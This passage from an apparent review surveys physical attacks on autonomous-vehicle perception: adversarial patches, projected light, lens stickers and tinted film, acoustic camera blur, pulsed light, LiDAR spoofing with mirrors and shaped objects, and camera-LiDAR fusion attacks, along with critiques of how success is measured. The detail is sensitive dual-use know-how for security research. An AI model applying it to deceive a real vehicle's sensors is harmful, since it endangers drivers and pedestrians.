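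To find out where the effect was lost, Wu, Lim and colleagues printed ordinary photographs, laid small printed patches on the people in them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" worked only slightly better than the posters, although they involved no real bodies, outdoor light or large prints. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression. But the dolls were also printed, so the test cannot separate camera errors from errors in the printed colours unless the prints were as accurate as the researchers believed.

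Biton and colleagues put more of the blame on the printer. They optimised patches for five objects with two versions of DPatch, applied them digitally, and then printed them on an industrial printer and photographed them from half a metre away. The car was a model 33 centimetres long. On YOLOv3 the confidence scores were:

| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
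| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the digital patches hid the cup and the plant, but the printed patches didn't hide any objects. The plant scored higher with the printed patch than with no patch. Across both detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, the average score was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. The weak effect of the printed patches is more surprising for Faster R-CNN, because those patches were made with Lee and Kolter's printable version of the attack. They lowered the average score only from 0.98 to 0.93.

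Biton and colleagues report that 99 per cent of a patch's pixels changed between the file and the photographed print, which they present as evidence for the printer's role. This figure includes even tiny differences, and 78 per cent of pixels differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene. The largest change in a single pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 brightness steps for the prints and 75 for the repeated photographs, though a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also cause a large value.

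### Optimising in front of the camera

Biton and colleagues avoided simulation altogether with a method called PAPLA. A projector shows the current patch on the object, a camera photographs the scene, and the attack algorithm updates the patch from the photograph and projects it again. The colours, the light and the camera's processing are then part of every iteration. For a potted plant, they compared this with patches learned on a computer:

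| Confidence score for the plant | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Learned and applied digitally | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Learned digitally, printed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Learned and applied by projector | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The projected patch lowered every score, but Faster R-CNN would still detect the plant at a threshold of 0.5. The patches also differed in both how they were learned and how they were displayed, since the digitally learned ones were printed as stickers and the ones learned in front of the camera were projected. The projector brightened areas around the patch, and images with the projection differed from the clean scene about four times as much as images with stickers. Projecting the digitally learned patch as well would have shown how much of the gain comes from learning in front of the camera.

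A patch learned this way can also be specific to one viewpoint. With the DPatch version on YOLOv3, the model car's confidence score was 0.16 through a single lens of a stereo camera, but 0.59 when Biton and colleagues took the higher score from its two lenses. The cup's score rose from 0.15 to 0.53. Unusually, the median reduction in the car's score grew with distance, from under 1 per cent at half a metre to 77 per cent at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack was probably strongest where detection was already close to failing.

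In an outdoor test on YOLOv4, the projector method lowered the confidence score of a real parked car from 0.95 to 0 and that of a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The method needs a clear line of sight, a stationary object and a projector that stays in place, whereas a printed patch needs no equipment once it is up.

### Patterns for an unknown detector

A printed pattern cannot adapt to the detector that happens to see it, so it has to work on models that the attacker never tested. Wu, Lim and colleagues measured this digitally for patches on people:

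| Average precision for people, in per cent | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey patch | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Optimised on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Optimised on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | 17.5 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

The YOLOv2 patch worked better on Faster R-CNN than the patch made for Faster R-CNN did, but the Faster R-CNN patch transferred poorly to YOLOv3. The last row is an ensemble attack, in which the attacker adds up the losses of several substitute models so that the patch exploits weaknesses they share. The ensemble patch did worse than the YOLOv2 patch on all three detectors. A well-chosen single substitute can therefore work better than an ensemble, but an attacker who cannot test on the target does not know which one to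 choose.

AdvAD, the attack of Zhu and colleagues, uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as substitutes and treats SSD as the unknown detector. It minimises

L = Σ_m a_m · L_m(p),

where L_m is the loss on model m. The weights a_m start equal, and in each iteration the attack lowers them along their own gradient and rescales them. Since the gradient of L with respect to a_m is L_m, this takes weight away from the model with the largest loss, which is the one that the patch fools least. The aim is to stop one stubborn detector from dominating.

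On COCO images, AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP to 32.1 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for a plain white patch and 37.5 per cent for the best earlier attack tested. The weighting contributed little to this, because removing it changed each detector's mAP by less than half a point. The choice of models used to optimise the patch mattered more. A patch optimised on Faster R-CNN and SSD lowered YOLOv5's mAP to 28.2 per cent, while one optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered it only to 33.1 per cent, so including a model in the ensemble did not guarantee a stronger attack on it. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches on vehicles and people. They describe the success rates as high but show only example pictures and give no figures.

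Explanations for these differences between architectures are mostly conjecture. In the poster test of Wu, Lim and colleagues, the YOLOv2 patch was most effective on FCOS, a detector they had not used in training. They suggest that FCOS relies on the centre of an object, which the posters covered. But unoptimised posters also covered the centre and did not fool FCOS, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of projected patches also depends on the model. A patch that Biton and colleagues projected onto a stop sign lowered its YOLOv3 score to zero and its YOLOv11 score by 31 per cent, but did not change its SSD, RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN scores. An attacker would have to guess which of these cases applies to a commercial car.

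### Clothes, vehicles and screens

Fabric folds and stretches, so a pattern on clothing rarely has the shape it had in training. Wu, Lim and colleagues printed their patches on sweatshirts and took 360 photographs of a person at ten locations, including control photographs in ordinary clothes. Sweatshirts with the pattern trained against YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector in about half of the photographs, but worked poorly against other detectors. FCOS, which the posters had fooled most easily, resisted the sweatshirts well. Adding simulated folds to the random transformations used in training made the patch less effective on both paper and cloth, probably because the harder training task produced a weaker pattern.

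Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals at a reduced scale, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without the decal. No decal succeeded, but they calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, which is above the 12.1 per cent they had found in simulation. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that upper bound corresponds to about 21 independent trials. An attack that works 12.1 per cent of the time would fail in all 21 trials in about 7 per cent of such tests. The experiment therefore shows that the attack was not strong, but not that printing weakened it. Shrestha and colleagues add that *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found a large gap between digital and physical results.

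A pattern shown on a screen does not have to be printed and can change as the camera moves. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues fixed flat screens to the back and side of a parked car and filmed it with a phone while walking around it from 4 metres away. When each screen showed one unchanging patch, the attack on YOLOv2 succeeded in 43 per cent of the frames with a single screen on the back and in 74 per cent with two screens. When they switched patches with the viewing angle, the attack succeeded in 80 per cent of the frames over a quarter circle. They counted a frame as a success whenever the detector did not report a car, even if it reported a truck or a bus. Patches designed to prevent all three labels succeeded in 72 per cent of the frames.

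The best loss in this quarter-circle test was the product of objectness and class score. Objectness alone reached only 40 per cent, although Thys and colleagues had found it the better target on the same detector. Hoory and colleagues worked in an underground car park, away from direct sunlight that would have reflected off the screens, and switched the patches by hand. A working version would also need a sensor on the car to locate the detector's camera.

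## Attacks with light and laser on cameras and LiDAR

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, or with the light that reaches it, instead of altering the objects. A printed patch affects the object that carries it and perhaps its surroundings, whereas a sticker on a camera lens appears over every stop sign in the camera's images. The detector then computes its scores as usual, but from an image or laser measurements that no longer match the road.

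### Stickers, scratches and film on the sensor

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a see-through sticker that hides stop signs but leaves most other objects detectable. Nobody can attach a pattern to a lens with pixel precision, so they used eight soft-edged oval dots. Each pixel under a dot becomes

x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · g,

where x is the original colour, g is the colour of the dot and a is its opacity, which falls from 0.4 at the centre to nearly zero at the edge. The optimiser moves, resizes, skews and recolours the dots.

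The loss has four parts. The confidence score for stop signs carries about three quarters of the weight. The other parts penalise overlap between the predicted and the true box, changes in the scores of other classes, and colours that a printer cannot produce. In preliminary experiments, only the product of objectness and class score gave adequate results, although Thys and colleagues had done better with objectness alone. A likely reason is that a sticker that lowers objectness across the whole image would also hide cars and pedestrians.

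For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the stickers on transparent sheets, put them on a webcam and filmed a computer screen that played driving videos. They ran YOLOv5 with a threshold of 0.4.

| Sticker on the lens | Stop signs missed, in per cent | Other objects missed, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised dots | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random dots | 20.57 | 19.27 |
| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
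| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

The optimised dots hid twice as many stop signs as the random ones and hardly any more of the other objects, so the sticker is selective, though imperfectly. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to respond. Zolfi and colleagues compare the 42.27 per cent with a fall of 42.47 points in average precision in their digital test. The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness does not show that the attack was no less effective when printed.

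In digital tests the sticker also worked on detectors it was not made for. Average precision for stop signs fell from 94.31 to 54.53 per cent on Faster R-CNN and from 81.54 to 57.36 per cent on YOLOv2. Some of that loss may come from poorer image quality, since random dots also lowered average precision.

Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured film, which they had not optimised, on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With red film the car did not detect a stop sign, and with cyan film its display showed a red traffic light as green. In the webcam test, plain colours also hid over 80 per cent of the other objects from the detector, which is close to covering the lens and should be easier for a car to notice.

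Damage to a lens can also change how far away an object appears, without removing the object from the output. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratch patterns that bias the distance a model estimates from a camera image. In tests with a stationary vehicle, the estimate fell by up to 10.7 per cent by day and rose by up to 16.9 per cent at one viewing angle at night. An increase of 16.9 per cent would make a car 20 metres away appear to be 23.4 metres away, possibly without changing its confidence score.

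At VehicleSec 2026, researchers from Munich presented "perspective-shift" attacks, in which the attacker puts a film over a LiDAR or a camera. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attack requires physical contact, but both sensors can be reached from outside the car. He gives no success rates, so his account does not show how effective the attack is.

### Patterns and figures made of light

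A projector lets an attacker alter a sign without touching it and switch the pattern off after one car has passed. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used this in *SLAP* to hide stop signs from detectors. Because the colour a camera records depends on the sign's surface, the projected colour and the ambient light, they photographed the sign under a series of plain projected colours and trained a small network to predict the recorded colour. They then optimised the projected image through this network and the detector to minimise the sum of the stop sign scores over all boxes. As with printed patches, they averaged over many simulated views and penalised abrupt colour changes.

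A projector can only add light, which limits the attack in bright surroundings. If the existing light gives a surface a brightness of 1 and the projector can add 4, the brightest parts of the pattern are five times as bright as the darkest. With ten times as much existing light, they are only 1.4 times as bright, and the pattern is faint. The final loss in Lovisotto and colleagues' optimisation rose accordingly, from 0.09 at 120 lux (a slightly dimmed lecture theatre) to 1.80 at 600 lux for YOLOv3, and from 0.08 to 5.92 for Mask R-CNN.

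They filmed a real stop sign indoors from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. In the dimmest setting, YOLOv3 missed the sign in over 99 per cent of frames. Mask R-CNN was more robust at short range and sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone. This fits the sensitivity to stop signs that Zhao and colleagues noticed in the same detector. At 300 lux the attack was already much weaker on Mask R-CNN, and by 600 lux it was clearly weaker on YOLOv3 too. Light levels on a clear day are about 400 lux at sunset and roughly 18,000 lux in full sun, so the attack is suited to dusk, night and dim interiors.

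Lovisotto and colleagues also drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, with the headlights on. Between 18 and 7 metres, the attack hid the sign from both detectors in over 77 per cent of cases, even though the team reused projections optimised indoors. The projector stood about 2 metres from the sign, where a driver or passer-by could have seen it.

A projected image can fool a detector without exploiting any weakness in the network. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed flat images of objects to two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630. Both treated an image that appeared for a fraction of a second as a real object. A road sign inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard caused a Tesla on Autopilot to stop suddenly. An earlier report with the same title (2020) describes false sign notices and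 steering into the oncoming lane.

Like the photographs of vehicles that Wang, He and colleagues placed on the road, such figures require no optimisation or access to the model. They should also transfer between detectors better than a computed pattern.

Attackers can also project light directly into the camera. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes projected patterns that use lens flare and automatic exposure to create objects or alter existing ones. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) covers several attacks on traffic sign recognition. In one, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a model misclassify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In another, flickering lamps produced stripes in the camera image that people at the scene could not see, because the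 camera records each image row by row. A third used reflective patches that are visible only under a car's headlights. All three attacks target sign classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about detectors.

### Sound that blurs the image

Some cameras have a stabiliser that uses small motion sensors to counteract shaking. Sound at a sensor's resonant frequency can cause a false motion reading. The stabiliser then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture even though the camera is steady. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect to attack object detectors.

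Each pixel of the blurred image B is the average of the places in the sharp image X that pass over it during the exposure:

B(i, j) = 1/(n + 1) · Σ_k X(i + u_k, j + v_k).

The false motion determines the shifts u_k and v_k. For a sideways acceleration a, the length of the blur is f · a · T²/(2u), where f is the focal length, T is the exposure time and u is the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time therefore quadruples the blur length. False rotation smears the image in arcs, and false motion along the viewing direction smears it towards or away from the centre.

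Ji and colleagues ran preliminary tests of YOLOv3 on images with simulated blur. A car scored 0.997 in the sharp image and 0.919 after slight blur, and it disappeared from the output after medium blur. If these scores came from a single sigmoid, the slight blur would have lowered the logit from 5.8 to 2.4. The sigmoid is almost flat near 1, so a large loss of evidence can lower a very high score only slightly. Blur also caused YOLOv3 to detect a person on an empty stretch of road with a score of 0.902, and to classify a car as a bus with a score of 0.99.

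The full attack searches over three accelerations and one rotation for the false motion that most disrupts detection. It needs only the detector's boxes and scores. To hide an object, it minimises the product of objectness and class score, plus a penalty for blur strength. In simulations on 200 images from each of two driving datasets, it hid every targeted object from five detectors, including the one in Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

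Creating a false detection of a chosen class was much harder, succeeding on average in 17 to 46 per cent of attempts, depending on the detector and dataset. False cars appeared in 58 to 91 per cent of attempts, but false stop signs in no more than 17 per cent. Blurring can turn many backgrounds into a car-like smear, whereas a stop sign needs a particular shape and colour.

In a moving vehicle, with a smartphone as the camera, the sound attack hid objects in 98.3 per cent of attempts, created them in 43.7 per cent and changed their class in 43.1 per cent. Heavy blur would hide many objects even without a search for the right blur, so the two lower rates are better evidence that the choice of blur matters. The attacker has to study a camera of the same model beforehand, and the attack has no effect on a camera without this kind of stabiliser. A later journal version, *Adversarial Computer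 Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, also tested the attack on two lane detectors.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take short exposures for bright areas and long ones for shadows, and merge them into a high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. The merging assumes that the lighting stays the same across exposures. Suppose a surface sends 10 units of light to the sensor per unit of time. An exposure of length 1 records 10 units and one of length 16 records 160, so both indicate a brightness of 10. If a flash adds 160 units during the long exposure alone, that exposure records 320 units and indicates a brightness of 20. The software must then merge two conflicting values for the same surface, and the result depends on the camera.

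Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, tested this on seven cameras in a dark room, comparing recordings under pulsed light with recordings under steady light of the same measured brightness. Under pulsed light, 50.0 per cent of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80 per cent darker, as were 33.7 per cent of those from a home security camera. Most of the other cameras produced a brighter image or lost contrast only locally. On one camera that does not merge exposures for HDR, 27 per cent of frames were still at least 50 per cent darker, though only 1 per cent were 80 per cent darker. Not all of the darkening therefore comes from HDR, and flashing light disturbs cameras in other ways too.

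The test closest to driving put a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light source 3 metres ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0 per cent of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8 per cent. The area around a pedestrian became brighter, and its contrast rose. OpenPilot's display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked path that it had shown with the light off.

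Domeke and colleagues measured brightness and contrast, not confidence scores. They state that their tests do not establish that object detection, planning or control failed. A cone with hardly any contrast would probably score lower, but a tracker might still keep it using the other 77 per cent of frames.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8 per cent even at the shortest distance. Domeke and colleagues do not expect the effect to carry over to sensors that record bright and dark areas at the same moment.

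### How a LiDAR detector scores an object

A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. Each pulse travels to an object and back, so an echo that arrives after time t gives a point at distance d = c · t/2, where c is the speed of light. The points from one sweep form a point cloud. PointPillars, a widely used detector, divides the ground into a grid and groups the points above each cell into a vertical column. A network turns each column into a list of features. Further layers then process the grid much like an image and output boxes with confidence scores.

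A real car gets a high confidence score because its points form the surfaces and edges that the network learned from other cars. An attacker can change the score by adding, removing or moving points. Distant cars are easier to imitate or erase because they consist of fewer points. If a LiDAR measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high receives about 280 points at 20 metres, 70 at 40 metres and 17 at 80 metres.

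**Adding points.** When an attacker's light reaches the sensor, the sensor may take it for an echo and compute a point from its time of arrival. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) carried out what they describe as the first security study of LiDAR-based perception in autonomous vehicles. Their goal was a false obstacle close in front of the car. A random scatter of points will not usually score as a vehicle, so the attacker has to choose an arrangement P that minimises

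L = −log s(X ∪ P),

where X is the real point cloud and s is the score of the false vehicle. This is the loss for an appearing attack on an image, except that the variables are positions of points instead of pixel colours. The difficulty is that a nearby car should have many points, about 1,100 at 10 metres in the example above. But a detector also has to recognise cars that are mostly hidden behind others, so it cannot insist on the full number.

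Laser signals can also hide real objects by removing their points from the LiDAR data, and Wang, He and colleagues cite 2023 work by Cao and colleagues as one example. If a sensor keeps only one echo per pulse, a stronger false signal can replace the real one. The columns where a car stands then contain no points, and the network gives them a score close to that of open road. Unlike a patch, this attack requires no knowledge of the network, because a detector that uses only LiDAR has no other data on the car once the points are gone.

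A physical object's shape can make genuine laser echoes produce misleading points. The attacker describes the object's surface as a mesh of small triangles, simulates where the laser pulses would hit it, and moves the triangles' corners in the direction that lowers the confidence score. Wang, He and colleagues list such meshes, including those from a 2020 work by Tu and colleagues, among the attacks that make detectors miss real objects. An object can hide itself, or hide a vehicle if its points change the features of the columns around it. Shapes can also raise a score. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which detectors reported 3D-printed polyhedra as vehicles.

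A mirror sends a laser pulse in another direction. If the pulse hits a wall and returns by the same route, the sensor places the point straight ahead, behind the mirror. With a mirror 10 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the false point appears at 15 metres. If the pulse never returns, the sensor doesn't measure whatever is behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) presents plain mirrors as a cheap, passive way to deceive a LiDAR.

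In its review of related work, *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes Shadow Hack, an attack that uses reflective sheets to remove the laser echoes from a patch of ground. This leaves a gap in the ground points like the one behind a real obstacle, which blocks the laser. The gap leads detectors to report an object that is not there, even though no points form its surface.

### Cost, aiming and range

The usual objection to LiDAR attacks, that they need specialised equipment, applies well to laser injection but much less to mirrors and reflective sheets, which cost little and have no electronics. Wang, He and colleagues raise this objection when they argue for road posters, naming laser components and industrial 3D printers as obstacles.

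Aiming is a more serious problem for an active attack. A car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres between sweeps of a 10 Hz LiDAR. To keep a beam within 5 centimetres of the sensor's centre from 50 metres away, the attacker must aim to within about 0.06 degrees while the car moves and vibrates. Success against a stationary sensor at close range is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work in traffic. Objects and mirrors need no aiming during the attack, but they work only from certain directions, and the attacker must place them in advance.

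Sensor design can also limit these attacks. To put a false point at a chosen distance, the attacker must know when the sensor fires. If a LiDAR varies its firing times unpredictably, false points scatter over many distances and no longer form the back of a car. A sensor can also mark its pulses with a code and reject light without that code. Neither measure helps against a mirror or a shaped object, because these return the sensor's own pulses with the correct timing and code. The measures also do not stop strong light from drowning out weak echoes, so they should protect better against false objects than against missing ones.

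### Whether a second sensor solves the problem

Most autonomous vehicles combine cameras with LiDAR, and a disagreement between the two can expose an attack. The protection depends on how the software combines their detections. If it accepts an object only when both sensors detect it, an attacker has to deceive both to make a fake car appear, but only one to hide a real car. If a detection from either sensor is enough, deceiving one can make a fake car appear, but hiding a real car requires deceiving both.

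Many systems instead give each sensor a weight, and one sensor can dominate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes a case in which a physical object caused false LiDAR detections, which then led to planning errors. The camera's view was correct, but it did not prevent the false result because the LiDAR dominated the fusion.

An attack can get past even a strict comparison of camera and LiDAR data, because a camera measures direction well and distance poorly. An object 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres covers the same angle as one 2.25 metres wide at 25 metres. False LiDAR points behind or in front of a real car can therefore fall inside its box in the camera image. The box then appears to confirm the points, and the system places the fused object at the wrong distance. This frustum attack is named after the pyramid-shaped space that an image box covers. Duke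 University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack compromised six architectures, three that use only LiDAR and three that combine it with a camera. The attack needs a real object in the right direction, so it can change an obstacle's apparent distance more easily than it can create an obstacle on an empty road.

An attacker could create a false object by giving the camera and LiDAR matching false evidence. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated this on 400 scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. Each simulated attack inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. A detector based on PointPillars reported the false object at roughly the intended place, with the right class and a confidence score above 0.5, in 85.5 per cent of attempts.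 The rate was 88 per cent for vehicles, with a mean score of 0.75 among the successes, and 83 per cent for pedestrians, with a mean of 0.56.

The pedestrian result depends heavily on the threshold. The median score of the successful pedestrians was 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude at least half of them and reduce the success rate to at most about 42 per cent. The inserted objects came from real scenes, so the detector correctly recognised realistic data. The experiment shows that this detector does not reject consistent false data, but not that anyone can produce such data on a road. Khan and Hasan assumed that both physical signals would succeed, but an attacker would have to deliver them within the same fraction of a second and keep them aligned as the car approached.

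A single physical object avoids the problem of alignment because its shape determines the LiDAR points, its appearance determines the pixels, and both come from the same place. An attacker can optimise one shape against both detectors at once, as an ensemble attack optimises one patch against several models. Gupta and Passerone cite work by Cao and colleagues from 2021 that used 3D-printed objects against combined camera and LiDAR perception. Such an attack needs neither a laser nor precise timing, so the arguments about aiming don't apply, but the object still has to work from each angle at which a car approaches.

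Some information comes from only one sensor. Domeke and colleagues point out that when pulsed light has spoiled the image, a LiDAR or radar may still detect a pedestrian but may not recover the meaning of a sign, the lane markings or the state of a traffic light. A car's LiDAR could therefore confirm that a traffic light is there, but not show that cyan film on the camera had made a red light look green.

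## How the success of an attack on a detector is measured

The same patch, tested on the same images and detector, can have a success rate of 60 per cent under one measure and 35 per cent under another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that published results are even harder to compare because studies also differ in the detectors and datasets they use, the classes they attack and the number of queries they allow.

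An invented example shows how much an attack's measured success depends on the definition of success. A detector finds the one pedestrian in each of 100 photographs. With an adversarial patch on each person, it misses 60 of them, meaning that no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the person's true box. For 25 of those 60, some box still touches the person. With a plain grey patch of the same size, the detector misses only 20 people, all of them among those 60.

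| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack success rate | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Conditional rate: only people found under the grey patch count | (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) | 50% |
| Difference from the grey patch | 60% − 20% | 40 points |
| Strict rate: no box may touch the person | (60 − 25) / 100 | 35% |

The 60 per cent includes people whom any square of that size would have hidden, and people whom the detector still partly found.

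### The fall in average confidence

Some studies measure how far the score falls, without asking whether the object disappears. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) compares a car's objectness s_i without a patch with its objectness s′_i with one, and averages the relative fall over n cars:

R = (1/n) · Σ_i (s_i − s′_i) / s_i.

Frames with and without a printed patch never match exactly, because the camera, the car and the light do not return to quite the same state. The paper therefore divides the average objectness in frames with the patch by the average in frames without it. With patches on the roofs of three cars, this ratio ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the car and the conditions.

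A large average fall in score may affect a robot less than a small one. If a patch lowers a nearby pedestrian's score from 0.86 to 0.55, a relative fall of 36 per cent, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the person. The same detector would miss a distant pedestrian whose score fell from 0.55 to 0.45, which is a fall of only 18 per cent. The 2021 paper also plots a detection rate against the threshold. This rate is the share of frames in which the car's score reaches the threshold with the patch, divided by the same share without it.

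The fall in confidence can even rank patches differently from mean average precision (mAP), the usual benchmark score. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports both measures for digital patches on a YOLOv3 model:

| Patch on the car's roof | mAP, in per cent | Average fall in objectness, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22 | – |
| Random pattern | 20.01 | 29.06 |
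| Optimised without simulated weather | 5.98 | 72.59 |
| Optimised with simulated weather | 4.10 | 53.76 |

The paper concludes from the objectness figures that simulating weather during optimisation weakens the patch, but measured by mAP, it makes the patch slightly stronger. The two measures disagree in this way for all three placements of the patch, with and without weather in the test images, although the paper describes them as consistent. The random pattern alone lowers mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the patch optimised without weather.

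### What mAP and the usual success rate count

Missed objects, false alarms and misplaced boxes all lower mAP, so *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, also reports misses and false alarms separately. Its attack made the detector miss 41 per cent of the real objects and report about one false object per image. A robot might drive on if the detector misses an object and brake if the detector reports a false one.

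The usual attack success rate is 1 − TP/TP′, where TP′ is the number of true objects and TP is the number that the detector still finds with the patch in place. This rate ignores false alarms, but it depends on the required IoU. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 by 200 pixels and the detector returns a box of 100 by 80 pixels around the head and chest. The IoU is 0.4, so if the required IoU is 0.5, the rate counts this pedestrian as hidden. mAP counts the pedestrian as missed and also counts the box as a false detection.

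Appearing attacks need a different criterion, which can be very lenient. *DisPatch* (2025) counts an attack as successful when a wrong box has a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. A box of 100 by 100 pixels around a patch of 32 by 32 pixels would meet the overlap requirement.

Most studies of hiding patches still rely on mAP. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier methods, eight of which used mAP. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also uses it for digital tests on seven detectors.

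### The strict rate and the loss of P3A

Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still brake for a box around a pedestrian's upper body, so an attack that leaves such a box has failed. For their attack, P3A, they count a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. They did not test whether a car would brake. A system that estimates distance from the height of the box would place the pedestrian in the example 2.5 times too far away, because the box is 80 pixels high instead of 200. Determining whether the car would brake requires a test of the whole vehicle.

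The strict rate is also lenient in one respect, because it counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. If each of five people independently had a 20 per cent chance of being hidden, the image would count as a success 67 per cent of the time. The strict rate can therefore exceed the usual one, which counts people individually. Even random patterns reached strict rates of 16 to 23 per cent, depending on the detector, so the rates for optimised patches need to be compared with that baseline.

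P3A's loss adds the position of the box to the two scores that earlier attacks minimised:

L = (1/N) · Σ_i max_j [o_j · c_j · IoU(b_j, b*_i)].

Here N is the number of images, o_j and c_j are the objectness and class score of box b_j, and b*_i is the box of the largest person in image i. The maximum runs over the ten boxes with the highest product of objectness and class score. Minimising the IoU alone reduced it to about 0.6 but left the confidence high enough for the detector to keep reporting the person.

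A box around the whole pedestrian with a score of 0.86 and an IoU of 0.9 contributes 0.77 to this loss. A box around the head with a score of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.2 contributes 0.16. Removing the head box therefore lowers the loss only slightly, even though that box alone makes the attack fail under the strict rate. Cao and colleagues observed such failures, with one box on the head and another over the patch and the lower body.

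P3A optimises each patch on one detector, using low-resolution photographs. Half the time it pads the photograph to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so that people fill a smaller share of the image, as they do in driving footage. The patches were tested on seven driving datasets, against detectors they had not been optimised on. Averaged over the eight detectors used for optimisation, the strict rate was 55 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for T-SEA, the earlier method on which P3A builds. The gain combines the effects of P3A's new loss and the padding. On three more recent detectors, RT-DETRv2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, P3A's rates ranged from 34 to 52 per cent.

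The measures do not always agree on which patch is better. Both patches in this comparison were optimised on YOLOv3, and the figures are averages over seven other detectors on COCO:

| Measure, in per cent | T-SEA | P3A | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP (lower is stronger) | 47.77 | 24.27 | P3A |
| Usual success rate | 47.02 | 55.38 | P3A |
| Strict success rate | 38.88 | 31.62 | T-SEA |

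In a physical test, Cao and colleagues measured the longest unbroken period without any detection. This measure is better for judging the effect on a tracker than the share of frames without a detection, because a tracker can bridge many short gaps but not one long one. They drove at about 7 km/h towards a person with a patch printed on A4 paper. The P3A patch hid the person from YOLOv4-tiny for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for three earlier patches. The experiment is weak evidence about faster traffic, because the long gap began only within 4 metres of the person, and Cao and colleagues report one duration per patch.

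### Controlling for what the patch covers

Any patch on a person hides part of that person, so some missed detections have nothing to do with the patch's pattern. Others are errors that the model would make without a patch. The simplest way to exclude these errors is to count only images that the model gets right without a patch, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) does for image classifiers. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead subtract the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one for each viewpoint. Neither method removes the effect of covering the object.

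Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, use a grey patch of the same size as a control. Their conditional attack success rate is

(number of people found under the grey patch but missed under the adversarial one) / (number found under the grey patch).

They prefer the conditional rate to subtraction, which can understate the attack's effect when the grey patch already hides many people. In the invented example, an attack that hid all 100 pedestrians would score 80 percentage points by subtraction but 100 per cent by the conditional rate.

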